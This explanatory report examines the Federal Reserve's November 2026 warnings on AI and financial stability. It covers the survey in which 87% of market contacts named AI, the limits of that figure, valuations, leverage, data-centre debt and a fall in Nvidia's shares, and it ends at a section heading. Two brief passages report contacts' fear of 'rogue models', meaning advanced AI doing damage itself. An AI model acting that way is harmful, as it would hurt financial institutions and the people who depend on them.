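# The US Federal Reserve's November 2026 warnings about AI and financial stability

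## How the Federal Reserve assesses financial stability

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a Financial Stability Report twice a year. In it, the Fed's governing body, the Board of Governors, assesses weaknesses in the US financial system. The series began with the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2018). The most recent edition came out on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026).

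AI took up much of that edition. The Board examined the fast-growing debt that finances the data centres where AI models run. It also surveyed people in the markets. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of them named AI as a salient risk, meaning a possible bad event that they consider important over the next 12 to 18 months. Three days later Michael Barr, one of the Board's governors, warned in a speech that AI agents could speed up bank runs. AI agents are software built on AI models that can take actions for a user, such as moving money. In the same weeks, journalists and analysts were asking how much AI debt US life insurers hold.

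### What the Board means by stability

In its May 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Federal Reserve Board calls a financial system stable when banks, other lenders and markets can keep providing households, communities and businesses with the financing they need, even after a bad event. This definition concerns how the system functions, so a fall in prices alone does not make it unstable. Shares could lose a fifth of their value and the system would still count as stable, as long as companies could still borrow and people could still get mortgages and withdraw their deposits. A much smaller loss could do more harm if it fell on a lender that many others depend on.

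A central bank monitors financial stability because its other duties depend on it. The Board lists those duties as full employment, stable prices, a sound banking system and efficient payments. When companies cannot borrow, they cut investment and then jobs, and lower interest rates do less to help if lenders are too weak to lend.

The Fed also draws on the assessment in its regulation. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, it required the largest banks to hold more and better capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. It also introduced stress tests and rules on how much cash and easily sold assets those banks must keep. The Board considers vulnerabilities when it sets the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital for large banks when the risk of unusual losses is high. These tools apply mainly to banks, but much of the worry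 in 2026 concerns hedge funds, life insurers and private lenders. For those firms, the Fed has to work with other agencies, directly or through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings US financial regulators together.

### Shocks and vulnerabilities

The Board distinguishes between shocks and vulnerabilities. A shock is a bad event, such as a fall in share prices, that may set off losses, and a vulnerability is a standing weakness, such as high debt, that makes a bad event do more damage. Most of each edition deals with vulnerabilities because staff can measure them as they build up or recede, whereas the Board regards shocks as inherently difficult to predict. The Federal Reserve refers readers to *Financial Stability Monitoring*, a 2015 review by Tobias Adrian, Daniel Covitz and Nellie Liang, for the research behind this approach.

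The Board discusses shocks in a separate, shorter chapter. It draws on talks with policymakers, community groups and market participants about the events that would worry them most, as it explains in *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. It then considers how such an event might spread, given the weaknesses it has already found. The 87% figure comes from this part of the assessment and reflects the concerns of the people consulted, not a forecast or rating by the Board.

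The ratings cover four vulnerabilities.

Asset valuations are a concern when prices are high relative to economic fundamentals or historical norms. An investor who pays $30 for each dollar of a company's expected annual profit could lose more than one who paid $15 if other investors lose their enthusiasm. The Board's main gauge for shares is the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is share prices divided by the earnings expected over the next 12 months. It also inverts that ratio and subtracts the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds after inflation. With a ratio of 20, expected earnings are 5% of the price, so if the bond yields 2% after inflation, the difference is 3 percentage points. That difference is a crude measure of the equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds. When the premium is small, investors are accepting little extra return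 for the risk.

Sheer size makes shares important here. US public equities were worth $83.1 trillion at the end of 2025, after growing 17.6% in a year. A 10% fall from that level would erase about as much value as the whole market in investment-grade corporate bonds, which stood at $8.3 trillion. (Investment grade means a credit rating that indicates a relatively low risk of default.)

Businesses and households that borrow can get into financial trouble if their incomes drop or their assets lose value. A company that borrowed to build a data centre, for instance, may have to cut spending or default if its main tenant leaves. The Fed calls borrowing that pays for data centres, AI chips and related infrastructure "advanced computing debt". Some of the borrowers are hyperscalers (the few very large companies that run cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google), and others are much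 smaller. Part of the money comes through private credit, which means loans that funds, insurers and other non-bank lenders make and that do not trade on public markets. Two further arrangements make it harder to see who would bear a loss. In circular financing, a supplier or large customer also funds or guarantees the company it trades with. In a residual value guarantee, a guarantor agrees to pay the shortfall if an asset, such as a batch of chips, is worth less than a set sum at a future date.

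Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital would allow, and the Board tracks it separately for financial firms. If a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $10 of its own money and $90 of loans, a 5% fall in the shares loses it $5, half its capital, and raises the ratio of its assets to its capital from 10 to 19. To get back to 10, it must sell $45 of shares, nearly half of what it has left, while prices are already falling. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy and institutional clients, are the usual example. Their gross assets, including those bought with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to a chart in Peck (2026), *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*. Some of that growth will have come from new investors and rising prices, so the figure is better evidence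 of the funds' size than of their leverage. A life insurer's cushion against losses is its statutory surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities under state accounting rules.

Funding risks arise when an institution has promised to return money at short notice but has invested it in assets it cannot sell quickly. The textbook case is a bank that funds 30-year mortgages with deposits its customers can withdraw today. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once, each fearing that the bank will run out of money. Depositors with balances above the federal insurance limit have the most reason to hurry because they could lose the uninsured part. The bank may then have to sell assets at fire-sale prices, and the losses can make a solvent bank insolvent. The sales also lower the value of the same assets for other holders.

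The Board pays particular attention to how the four weaknesses interact. High valuations leave room for a larger fall in prices, leverage forces investors to sell as prices fall, and fragile funding gives investors a reason to pull their money out before the selling is over. A financial system with only one of these weaknesses can withstand a good deal of bad news.

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that some risks may be too new or too hard to quantify for its current framework to capture. This limitation matters for AI because balance sheets record debt and leverage, but there is no comparable long record of how AI agents behave with customers' deposits in a panic. A danger of that kind could therefore grow without changing any of the four ratings.

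### The ratings in May and November 2026

*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), by the reporter Fan Zhijing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, goes through the November edition category by category. The ratings it reports, translated here, match those of May.

| Vulnerability | May 2026 | November 2026 | The Board's main observations in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset valuations | Elevated | Elevated | Share prices high relative to expected earnings; Treasury yields up significantly since May |
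| Borrowing by businesses and households | Moderate | Moderate | Overall debt moderate; rapid growth in advanced computing debt |
| Leverage in the financial sector | Notable | Notable | Banks sound; hedge fund leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013; leverage high at life insurers |
| Funding risks | Moderate | Moderate | Pressure on bank deposits well below its 2022 peak; some lending funds still limiting withdrawals |

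The Board changed none of its four ratings in six months, while the share of contacts naming AI rose from 50% to 87%. The ratings can stay the same because each covers a very broad category and the Board's framework sets no numerical thresholds for terms like "moderate". In November, the Board rated borrowing "moderate" when household debt was below its historical median relative to the size of the economy and business debt was still in the top quarter of its historical range. Advanced computing debt can grow very quickly within that category without changing the overall rating.

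The Board rated valuations as elevated, as it had a year earlier in the Federal Reserve's *Overview* (2025). The forward price-to-earnings ratio had fallen over the past year because investors expected higher earnings, 樊 reported, so the decline is reassuring only if those earnings arrive. The equity premium stayed near the bottom of its historical range. According to 第一财经's *美联储警示* (2026), a short item from the same outlet, the Board attributed part of the high valuations to enthusiasm for what it called "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Board added that worries about companies' spending and borrowing plans had tempered the enthusiasm.

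The "notable" label for financial leverage covers institutions in very different condition. Banks reported capital near historical highs in both editions, although they still carried sizeable losses on fixed-rate assets, whose market value falls when long-term interest rates rise. The concern was about the largest life insurers and about hedge funds, where a small number of funds account for much of the borrowing.

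The withdrawal limits in the last row involve business development companies, funds that lend mostly to smaller and private firms. In the spring, investors who were worried about loan quality asked some of these funds for their money back, and some of the funds limited withdrawals. As of November, investors were still taking out more than they put in. The Board nevertheless kept its rating of funding risks at moderate, in part because government money market funds, historically the least prone to mass withdrawals, had accounted for most of the growth in cash-like investments.

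### Who spoke, and when

The November warnings came from several quarters within a short time, and news coverage tends to run them together as "the Fed warns". The order of events was this:

- **8 May 2026.** The Board published its spring edition, using information available up to 23 April.
- **September and October 2026.** Market contacts answered the survey for the autumn edition. The closing date was 28 October, according to 汇通财经's *美联储最新调查预警* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.
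- **13 November 2026.** The Board published the autumn edition, with its own ratings and the contacts' answers.
- **16 November 2026.** Barr gave his speech at a conference in Milan, as described in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).
- **November 2026.** Journalists and outside analysts turned to life insurers' holdings of AI debt.

The Board gives its own views in the ratings and in its analysis of data-centre debt, while the survey reports the opinions of its contacts. 信報's *聯儲局調查* notes that the contacts answered before the latest turbulence at the chipmaker Nvidia and before the results of the US midterm elections, so their answers reflect neither.

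*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026) was Barr's fourth speech in a year to be devoted entirely to AI. A note to his February 2025 speech on AI, published by the Federal Reserve, states that the views are his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues. In the 2026 speech, he took up some of the concerns in the Board's report and, as Reuters reported, added several more. One was herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at the same time, here because they rely on AI models. Another was that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorised an AI agent to act in an account. Barr spoke as one governor, so the concerns he added are not findings of the Board.

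The reporting on life insurers draws on outside analysts, so it is less directly tied to the Fed. The Board itself rates the insurers' leverage and funding. In May, it placed leverage at the largest life insurers well into the top quarter of its historical range. It also noted growth in their nontraditional liabilities, a source of funding risk that was still small relative to the assets backing their ordinary business. High leverage would make losses on AI debt more damaging to an insurer, but it does not indicate how much of that debt the insurer owns.

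## What the survey behind the phrase "top risk" measured

Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the Fed's regional banks, asked a small group of market professionals which shocks would do the most damage, and more of them mentioned AI than anything else. Much of the news coverage in mid-November reported that the Federal Reserve had named AI the top risk to the financial system, but the Board made no such ranking. The survey is good evidence that worry about AI had become very common among the people the New York Fed talks to, but much weaker evidence about how likely an AI-related crisis is or how bad one would be.

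### The question and the answers

New York Fed staff run the survey twice a year and approach the contacts themselves. In the spring of 2026 they heard from 20 people, including professionals at banks, investment funds, advisory firms and broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and for themselves. The survey question, which the Federal Reserve printed beneath the results, was which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would, "if realized", do the most harm to the way the US financial system works. Contacts can name several, and the published figure for each risk is the share who named it.

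The autumn round took place in September and October. now財經's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a copy of the 信報 article on the survey, gives the percentage of respondents who chose each of the five leading answers. The last column of the table below converts these percentages into numbers of respondents.

| Shock | Share of contacts | Number, in a group of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87% | 20 |
| A fall in the price of risky assets | 52% | 12 |
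| Higher long-term interest rates | 48% | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 43% | 10 |
| Sustainability of government debt | 43% | 10 |

The press accounts omit the number of contacts, but it was almost certainly 23. Among all group sizes below 46, only 23 yields every percentage in the table after rounding. A group of 24, for example, could not produce 52%, because 12 people make 50% and 13 make 54%. The November 2025 edition also had 23 contacts, and the rounds since 2022 for which a count is available had between 20 and 26.

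The five answers received 63 mentions in total, or 2.7 per contact. Contacts did not have to pick a single greatest risk, so 87% is the share who mentioned AI, not the share who put it first. The figure would be the same if all 20 contacts who mentioned AI considered it only their third-greatest worry.

### What 20 out of 23 can show

The group is so small that each contact's answer moves a result by more than 4 percentage points. One person separates a fall in risky assets from higher long-term rates, and one more separates higher rates from cyberattacks and government debt. The order of the risks below AI could have been different if one contact had not taken part, but AI's lead of eight people is more secure.

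The rise since the spring is also larger than chance would easily produce. In the spring, 10 of 20 contacts cited AI, and in the autumn 20 of 23 did. If both groups were random samples, the 95% margin of error would run from about 30% to 70% in the spring and from about 68% to 95% in the autumn. A difference at least this large would occur roughly one time in fifty if opinion had not changed.

But the groups are not random samples, and a margin of error does not account for that. New York Fed staff choose people they expect to be informative. Those people work in a few related businesses, read the same research and talk to each other, so 20 similar answers are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones. The Fed's published summaries also do not give the number of contacts who took part in successive rounds. If few did, some of the rise may come from the choice of contacts rather than from people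 changing their minds. Either way, the 87% describes this group and can't be generalized to Wall Street, let alone to bankers, insurers and investors in general.

### How often, how likely and how bad

Contacts do not rank the shocks by harm, although the question seems to call for that, since they are asked to suppose that the shock has happened. In May, they regarded a successful cyberattack as the shock with the most severe potential consequences, yet cyberattacks came ninth of the 13 risks on the Federal Reserve's chart. Six months earlier, they had made the same judgement about severity, and cyberattacks were last on a list of 12. People seem to name the shocks that they fear and half expect, and to leave out some that would be worse but feel remote.

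The pattern held in November. According to 樊, contacts thought that cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences, although fewer than half of them named either one. AI, the most common answer, was not one of those two, but the answers overlap because some of the contacts who named AI had AI-driven cyberattacks in mind.

The survey includes no question about how likely each risk is, so the number of mentions cannot show how dangerous a risk is. Suppose twenty contacts name a risk that has a 20% chance of happening and would cost the economy 1% of its output, while ten name another that has a 5% chance and would cost 10%. The expected loss is 0.2% of output from the first and 0.5% from the second, so the risk with half the mentions is two and a half times as serious. The published results do not show whether AI is more like the first risk or the second.

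The Board does not treat the count as a ranking. In the May edition's survey chapter, the Board itself examined three near-term risks: cyberattacks, a long conflict in the Middle East, and a further rise in long-term interest rates. Half of the contacts had named AI and half had named private credit, but neither topic had its own heading. The Board discussed AI mainly as something that helps attackers find weaknesses in software.

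### Several worries under one heading

The survey contacts who answered "AI" in the autumn had three main concerns, according to RYT9's *เฟดชี้ AI เป็นความเสี่ยงอันดับ 1* (2026), a Thai news item. The first was high share prices, which could fall if profits disappoint. The second was cybersecurity, covering both attacks by sophisticated state-backed groups and damage that advanced AI models might do themselves. The third was the increasingly complex financing of AI businesses. These risks would start in different places, hit different institutions and call for different responses from a regulator.

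Combining the three areas raises the count. Suppose they account for all 20 answers. If every contact had all three in mind, each worry would have 20 supporters. If every contact had only one in mind, the answers could split as evenly as 7, 7 and 6, and the most common AI worry would have the support of just 30% of the group, well below cyberattacks and government debt. The published total would be 87% in both cases, and the truth is presumably somewhere in between.

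The headings also overlap. Cyberattacks and a fall in risky assets each have their own line in the results, but a contact who expects disappointing AI profits to bring down the stock market could reasonably count towards both AI and risky assets. The overlap can lower the count for AI as well as raise it. In the spring, contacts who named private credit mentioned that AI was disrupting some of the companies that borrow from private lenders, and many who named a fall in risky assets thought AI valuations might trigger it.

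What goes under the AI heading has changed, too, which complicates the trend. The sequence looks simple:

| Edition | Contacts naming AI | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9% (2 of 22) | Not described |
| November 2025 | 30% (7 of 23) | A turn in sentiment that drags down share prices, with losses in public and private markets |
| May 2026 | 50% (10 of 20) | Share prices, debt-funded investment, job losses |
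| November 2026 | 87% (20 of 23) | Share prices, cyberattacks and rogue models, complex financing |

The April 2025 figure comes from a table that the Federal Reserve published with a speech by its vice chair, and the numbers of people are calculated from the size of each group. The Federal Reserve's November 2025 summary described the worry about AI as essentially one about the stock market, in which falling stock prices would damage jobs and credit. By May 2026 contacts were also worried about the debt behind the investment and the possibility that AI itself would weaken the labour market. Cybersecurity entered the summary of AI worries only in the latest round. Some of the jump from 50% to 87% may therefore come from contacts whose main concern was hacking, and who would have counted only under "cyberattacks" six months earlier. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the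 share naming cyberattacks separately also rose.

A broad heading has topped the list before. In November 2025 the leading answer was "policy uncertainty", at 61%. Pete Schroeder, reporting for Reuters, noted that this figure combined worries about trade, the independence of the central bank and the availability of economic data. Trade alone had topped the list in April of that year, but by late October it was no longer a separate item. The autumn 2022 results listed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a conflict between China and Taiwan separately, while later results have a single line for "geopolitical risks". These changes in the headings make comparisons over several years less reliable.

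### What led the earlier surveys

AI was not among the leading risks in either 2022 survey. The top answer has changed in almost every edition with available results.

| Edition | Most often named |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine (77%) |
| November 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, level with persistent inflation and tighter monetary policy (62% each) |
| October 2023 | Persistent inflation and losses on commercial property (about three-quarters) |
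| November 2024 | Sustainability of US government debt |
| April 2025 | Global trade |
| November 2025 | Policy uncertainty (61%) |
| May 2026 | Geopolitical risks (75%), just ahead of an oil shock (70%) |
| November 2026 | AI (87%) |

The 2023 and 2024 entries come from Insurance Journal's *Inflation, Commercial Real Estate Among Top Financial Stability Concerns* (2023) and investingLive's *Fed* (2024). AI's 87% is the highest share in the table, and its lead over the second answer is unusually wide. In May 2026, the top two answers differed by only one contact.

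The list follows the news closely. No contact named an oil shock in the autumn of 2025, but 14 out of 20 did the following spring, because a conflict with Iran had broken out and was disrupting energy supplies. The Ukraine war tied for first in late 2022 and ranked eleventh a year later, though the fighting continued. The share of contacts worried about economic weakness in China rose from 12% to 44% between May and October 2023, Insurance Journal also reported. Trade returned to the list in late 2024 for the first time since May 2020, according to investingLive. It ranked first the next spring and no longer had a separate line by the autumn.

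A high count often reflects events that everyone can already see, so a survey like this gives little advance notice. The contacts' concerns can still be justified, since an oil shock is more likely once a war has started in an oil-producing region. AI fits the pattern reasonably well. By October 2026, borrowing to fund data centres had been growing fast for more than a year, and investors had spent much of that time arguing about whether it would pay off.

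### The survey before the bank failures of 2023

The best available test of the survey is the failure of three large regional banks in the spring of 2023. New York Fed staff had questioned 26 contacts between late August and mid-October 2022, so the failures fell well within the 12 to 18 months the survey is meant to cover.

The Federal Reserve's November 2022 chart listed ten leading risks. Inflation and Ukraine came first, followed by strained market liquidity and higher energy prices, at 54% each, and a conflict between China and Taiwan, at 42%. The other five were lightly regulated non-bank lenders, a European recession, supply chains, the strength of the dollar and emerging economies. Trouble at US banks was not on the chart because only 12% of contacts, 3 of 26, had mentioned it, according to regreport.info's *Stress among banks, commercial, residential real estate, saw biggest upticks*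 (2023). In the first survey after the bank failures, the share was 56%.

Sixteen of the contacts named persistent inflation and the tighter monetary policy that would follow, and rising interest rates did turn out to be a large part of what went wrong. Higher rates caused losses on bonds, which gave depositors a reason to doubt the weakest banks. But the contacts missed where the trouble would occur. Some mentioned funding markets and the functioning of securities markets as ways tighter policy could cause trouble, but the Fed's summary of their answers contains nothing about depositors withdrawing their money.

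The Board's own analysis also missed this. In the same edition, the Board rated funding risks at domestic banks as low, on the grounds that they held large amounts of easily sold assets and relied little on short-term borrowing from other institutions.

A single episode cannot establish a success rate, and it is hard to score the risks that contacts named but that did not happen. Eleven of the 26 contacts named a conflict between China and Taiwan, for example, and no war followed within the period. That does not show they were wrong to worry, since a real risk may never happen. The 2022 survey suggests that contacts in 2026 may well be right that AI is a source of pressure, but that the number of mentions gives very little help in identifying which institution would fail first.

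### From "most cited" to "top risk"

In May, the Board described the leading answers as the "top-cited" risks. Headline writers tend to drop "cited", which changes the meaning. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) fairly attributes the claim to a "Fed Survey", but a count of mentions cannot establish which threat is biggest. The summary beneath the headline is more careful and reports that 87% of respondents saw AI as a significant risk. The headline's reference to the global economy probably comes from the Fed. The survey question concerns only the US financial system, but the caption to the May results refers to risks to "the U.S. financial system and the broader global economy".

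Other outlets went further. RYT9's headline says the Fed itself named AI as the number one risk, although the article correctly attributes the view to respondents. *استطلاع الفيدرالي* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, describes a marked rise in the number of participants who see AI as the biggest risk, but the survey never asked which risk was biggest. 汇通财经 made the same mistake in its headline, which says more than 80% of respondents are "most worried" about AI, and then described respondents as unanimous, although three of the 23 did not mention AI. now財經's headline accurately says that 87% of respondents list AI as a prominent financial stability risk.

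The Board had tried to prevent this confusion by attaching a note to the survey in the previous two editions, stating that the answers do not represent the views of the Board or the New York Fed. The Board's announcement of the November edition, at least as Newsroom America summarised it, mentioned neither AI nor any leading risk.

The loose headlines are still closer to the truth than they might have been in an earlier year, because the Board itself wrote at length about AI in November. It covered the debt behind data centres and the possibility that an unexpected drop in profits could pull down markets, credit and investment together. The Fed was concerned about AI, but it had not weighed AI against every other danger and ranked it first.

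第一财经 reported that the Board's remarks on share prices contained "super intelligence", President Trump's term for AI, but this is unconfirmed. The longer article by 樊, for the same outlet, uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in the same passage and does not mention Trump. The 信報 article also uses the ordinary term when it reports the Board's remarks on valuations. A translator might well have replaced an unusual English phrase with the ordinary term, and 樊 puts quotation marks around the term at one point, which could reflect such a phrase in the original, but this is weak evidence. The phrase would in any case belong to the Board's discussion of share prices, as the accounts of the survey consistently refer to artificial intelligence.

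## How a fall in AI share prices could spread

In the November edition, the Board described how trouble at AI companies could reach the rest of the economy. According to now財經, an unexpected drop in corporate earnings could bring down markets, tighten credit and reduce investment, which would slow growth. High leverage in parts of the financial sector could make the slump worse. How far shares would fall depends partly on how expensive they are beforehand, which the Board measures in two main ways.

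### What the two valuation measures show

The forward price-to-earnings ratio can fall while share prices rise. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and analysts expect its companies to earn 4 over the coming year, so the ratio is 25. A year later, the index has risen to 115 and expected earnings to 5, so the ratio is 23. Investors are paying 15% more for the same companies, but the ratio has fallen because expected earnings grew by 25%.

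The same thing happened to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the past year, but its ratio was still above its historical median in November, according to 樊.

The equity premium also depends on bond yields, so it can shrink even when the ratio falls. At a ratio of 25, expected earnings are 4% of the price, and if the ten-year Treasury bond yields 2% after inflation, the premium is 2 percentage points. If the ratio falls to 23, expected earnings rise to 4.3% of the price, but if that yield also rises to 2.6%, the premium shrinks to 1.7 points.

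Something similar may have happened in 2026, since Treasury yields rose significantly between the May and November editions. The table below gives the Board's descriptions over two and a half years. The November 2025 entries come from that edition's *Asset Valuations* chapter.

| Edition | Forward price-to-earnings ratio | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Upper end of its range | Well below its median |
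| November 2025 | Well above its median | Well below its median |
| May 2026 | Upper part of its range | Well below its median |
| November 2026 | Above its median | Near the bottom of its range |

The ratio's history goes back to 1989, according to the Federal Reserve's 2024 edition, so the range includes the technology boom of the late 1990s. The November 2026 wording is slightly milder than before, which is consistent with a fall in the ratio. The wording comes from a Chinese summary, though, and the translation may have lost some of the Board's finer distinctions. Press accounts give no figure for either measure.

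The Board attributes part of the high valuations to enthusiasm for AI. The Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026) prints "super intelligence" in English in its account of this statement, which makes it more likely that the Board used President Trump's term.

### From disappointing earnings to a slower economy

The Board's sequence starts only if companies earn less than investors expect. In January 2026, Fed staff attributed high share prices partly to expectations of strong earnings growth at technology firms, according to minutes quoted in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). In the example above, suppose expected earnings fall back from 5 to 4. If investors still pay 23 times earnings, the index falls from 115 to 92, a loss of 20%. If the disappointment also lowers what they will pay to 20 times earnings, the index falls to 80, a loss of 30%.

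Optimists reply that the demand is real. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, says in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) that customers would switch to Nvidia's rivals if its chips fell behind, and that "the demand for the chips is not going down". This is a good argument about the companies that sell chips, but a weaker one about their customers, which still have to earn enough from AI to justify the cost. Chip sales could stay strong for some time while those customers lose money.

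The Board wrote in its November 2025 edition that high valuations "may increase the possibility of outsized drops" in asset prices (quoted in American Banker's *Fed points to market froth as leading stability risk*). The Bank of Canada gives the same reasoning in *Financial markets*.

But the measures are useless for predicting when prices will fall. The ratio was already near the top of its range in spring 2024, when the S&P 500 stood at roughly 5,000. An investor who sold then would have missed a gain of about 50% by 12 November 2026, when the index closed at 7,592.

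A fall in share prices could plausibly tighten credit, but this is less certain. Lenders take a lower share price as a sign that less profit will be available to repay them, and it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive. In November, the spread on corporate bonds, the extra yield they pay over Treasuries to compensate for risk, was below its long-run median, so it had plenty of room to rise. If a company's spread went from 1 percentage point to 2, each $10 billion of new bonds would cost it another $100 million a year. AI-related borrowers now account for nearly a third of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, so a rise in their spreads would affect many investors.

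In January, however, Fed staff were not very worried about technology companies' debt. According to that month's minutes, as quoted by Fortune, they expected more borrowing to finance AI but noted that most technology firms had low debt. Companies with little debt and a lot of cash don't need easy credit.

That objection has weakened since. In November, the Board noted that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to issue debt, but 樊's account adds "at least until this year". The smaller companies that build and run data centres never had such strong cash flow. Still, credit conditions had not tightened much by November. Spreads were low in May, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). Since then, those on investment-grade bonds had barely moved and those on riskier bonds had risen slightly.

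If credit tightened, companies that depend on loans would probably delay or cancel projects first. The hyperscalers could keep building, and may prefer to spend through a slump if they fear losing ground to rivals, but their shareholders might not let them. Worries about capital spending and debt plans were already holding down share prices in November, which gives managers a reason to cut spending even when they can afford to continue.

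The last step is the effect of AI investment on the economy as a whole. The Board described AI investment as an important driver of US growth in 2026, but press accounts of the edition give no percentage. Any figure would depend heavily on the method, including whether it subtracts imports. If the economy grows by 2% in a year when AI investment rises by an amount equal to 1% of output, AI investment accounts for half of growth. But if 60% of the extra equipment comes from abroad, subtracting those imports reduces the share to a fifth.

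Growth also depends on the change in investment, not its level. If companies spent the same amount the next year, AI investment would add nothing to growth, and if they returned to the earlier level, it would subtract a percentage point. Growth would therefore slow even if spending only stopped rising. Foreign manufacturers make many of the chips, so they would bear part of any cut. This is the best reason to think that the damage to US output would be smaller than one would expect from the sums companies spend on data centres.

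A large fall in share prices can slow the economy even if it doesn't affect credit, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. A 20% fall in US public equities from their level at the end of 2025 would erase $16.6 trillion. If shareholders cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, an assumption chosen only for illustration, their spending would drop by about $500 billion a year. Some of that drop would occur outside the United States, because foreigners own part of the market.

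### How borrowed money could enlarge the fall

Hedge funds' leverage was at a record high in November and concentrated in a few funds. They borrow to make many kinds of trade, including in Treasuries, interest-rate derivatives (contracts whose value depends on interest rates) and shares.

Leverage matters because of margin calls, when lenders demand more cash or collateral after the assets behind a loan lose value. A fund that cannot meet the call has to sell assets. For example, a fund might have $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans, invested half in AI shares and half in Treasuries. Its lenders allow it to hold assets worth up to five times its capital.

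- AI shares fall by 10%. The fund loses $0.5 billion, which leaves it with assets of $9.5 billion and capital of $1.5 billion.
- Five times its capital is now $7.5 billion, so it has to sell $2 billion of assets.
- If it sells only shares, it has $2.5 billion of them left. Suppose its sales, and those of similar funds, push the price down by another 5%. The fund loses a further $125 million and has to sell another $0.5 billion.

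An investor with no loans would also have lost 10% on the shares, but could have waited for the price to recover. At five times leverage, each dollar lost forces the fund to sell four dollars of assets, and at ten times leverage, nine dollars. Lenders can force larger sales by becoming cautious. If they had cut the limit from five times to four after the first fall, the fund would have had to sell $3.5 billion straight away instead of $2 billion.

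The fund might well sell its Treasuries first, because they are easier to sell. A loss on AI shares would then lead to selling in the government bond market, which has nothing to do with AI. The largest funds add to this danger because a fund ten times as big as the one in the example would have to sell $20 billion after the first fall. Supervisors and lenders can watch a few large funds more easily than hundreds of small ones, though.

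The leverage series starts in 2013, after the financial crisis of 2007–09, so its highest reading may not be the highest ever. Leverage had already reached its highest level since 2013 in the November 2025 edition, as Schroeder reported at the time. *Fed Flags High Financial Sector Leverage*, by Nicolaci da Costa, quotes the Board's description in that edition of a steady increase over "the past few years". The data also lag. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the May 2026 edition, used data on hedge funds' assets that ended in the third quarter of 2025, more than seven months before publication.

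The published accounts do not show how much of the borrowing pays for AI shares. A fund with most of its loans in Treasury trades would lose little directly if AI shares fell. Many funds also sell some shares short, which makes them money if the price of those shares falls. The record is therefore good evidence that forced selling could be large after a shock somewhere, but only indirect evidence about a shock that starts with AI.

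### Nvidia's shares in November

Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 12 November, the day before the Board published its report and two weeks after the survey closed. Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned with immediate effect and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would temporarily replace him. The cause was a scandal over Huang's private life rather than a profit warning (ABC News, *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026).

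The shares dropped by as much as 14% when trading opened but finished only 4.3% lower. The rest of the market hardly followed, as the closing figures from Xinhua show:

| Share, index or yield | Change on 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −4.34% |
| S&P 500 | −0.35% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.39% |
| AMD (rival chipmaker) | +5.86% |
| Broadcom (rival chipmaker) | +5.54% |
| Nebius (AI cloud company) | −16.84% |
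| Ten-year Treasury yield | Up from 4.98% (10 November) to 5.1% |

Some of the larger loss estimates date from early in the day. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) puts the week's loss in Nvidia's market value at about $800 billion, but AFP published that figure in the first hour of trading, before most of the recovery. Tangermann (2026), in *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, counted well over $1 trillion in lost value when the shares were still down about 7%. He considered the company's underlying business strong.

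*Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (Associated Press, 2026) says the market "largely absorbed" that day's swings in Nvidia and oil prices. If Nvidia made up about 6% of the S&P 500, its fall would account for about three-quarters of the index's decline, and the other companies together would have lost only about 0.1%. This is mildly reassuring, because a steep drop in the best-known AI share did not set off general selling even though valuations were high and hedge-fund leverage was at a record.

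It is a poor test of the Board's sequence, though, because the bad news concerned one company. Investors could sell Nvidia and buy AMD or Broadcom, expecting them to win its customers. But if chip buyers cut their orders, all three suppliers would suffer and investors would have no obvious rival to switch to. A single day is also too short for lenders to change their terms or for companies to revise their building plans.

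The fall in Nebius's shares is closer to the kind of event the Board had in mind. The shares fell after the company's quarterly report even though revenue had risen sharply from a year earlier, so fast growth evidently did not satisfy investors. But Nebius is far smaller than Nvidia, and its fall did not cause a wider market decline either.

Borrowing costs rose on 12 November for reasons that had little to do with AI. Traders put the chance of a Fed rate increase in December at about 91%, and oil prices jumped as hopes of a deal with Iran faded. Investors often buy Treasuries when they fear losses on shares, which pushes yields down. This time yields rose, so a fund that held Treasuries to cushion losses on its shares would have lost money on both.

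Short bets could have failed in the same way. A fund that owned $1 billion of Nvidia shares and had sold $1 billion of AMD shares short would have lost about $43 million on Nvidia and $59 million on AMD, on a day when the S&P 500 barely moved. With five times leverage, those losses would have forced it to sell about $400 million of assets.

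## How much data-centre debt there is and who owes it

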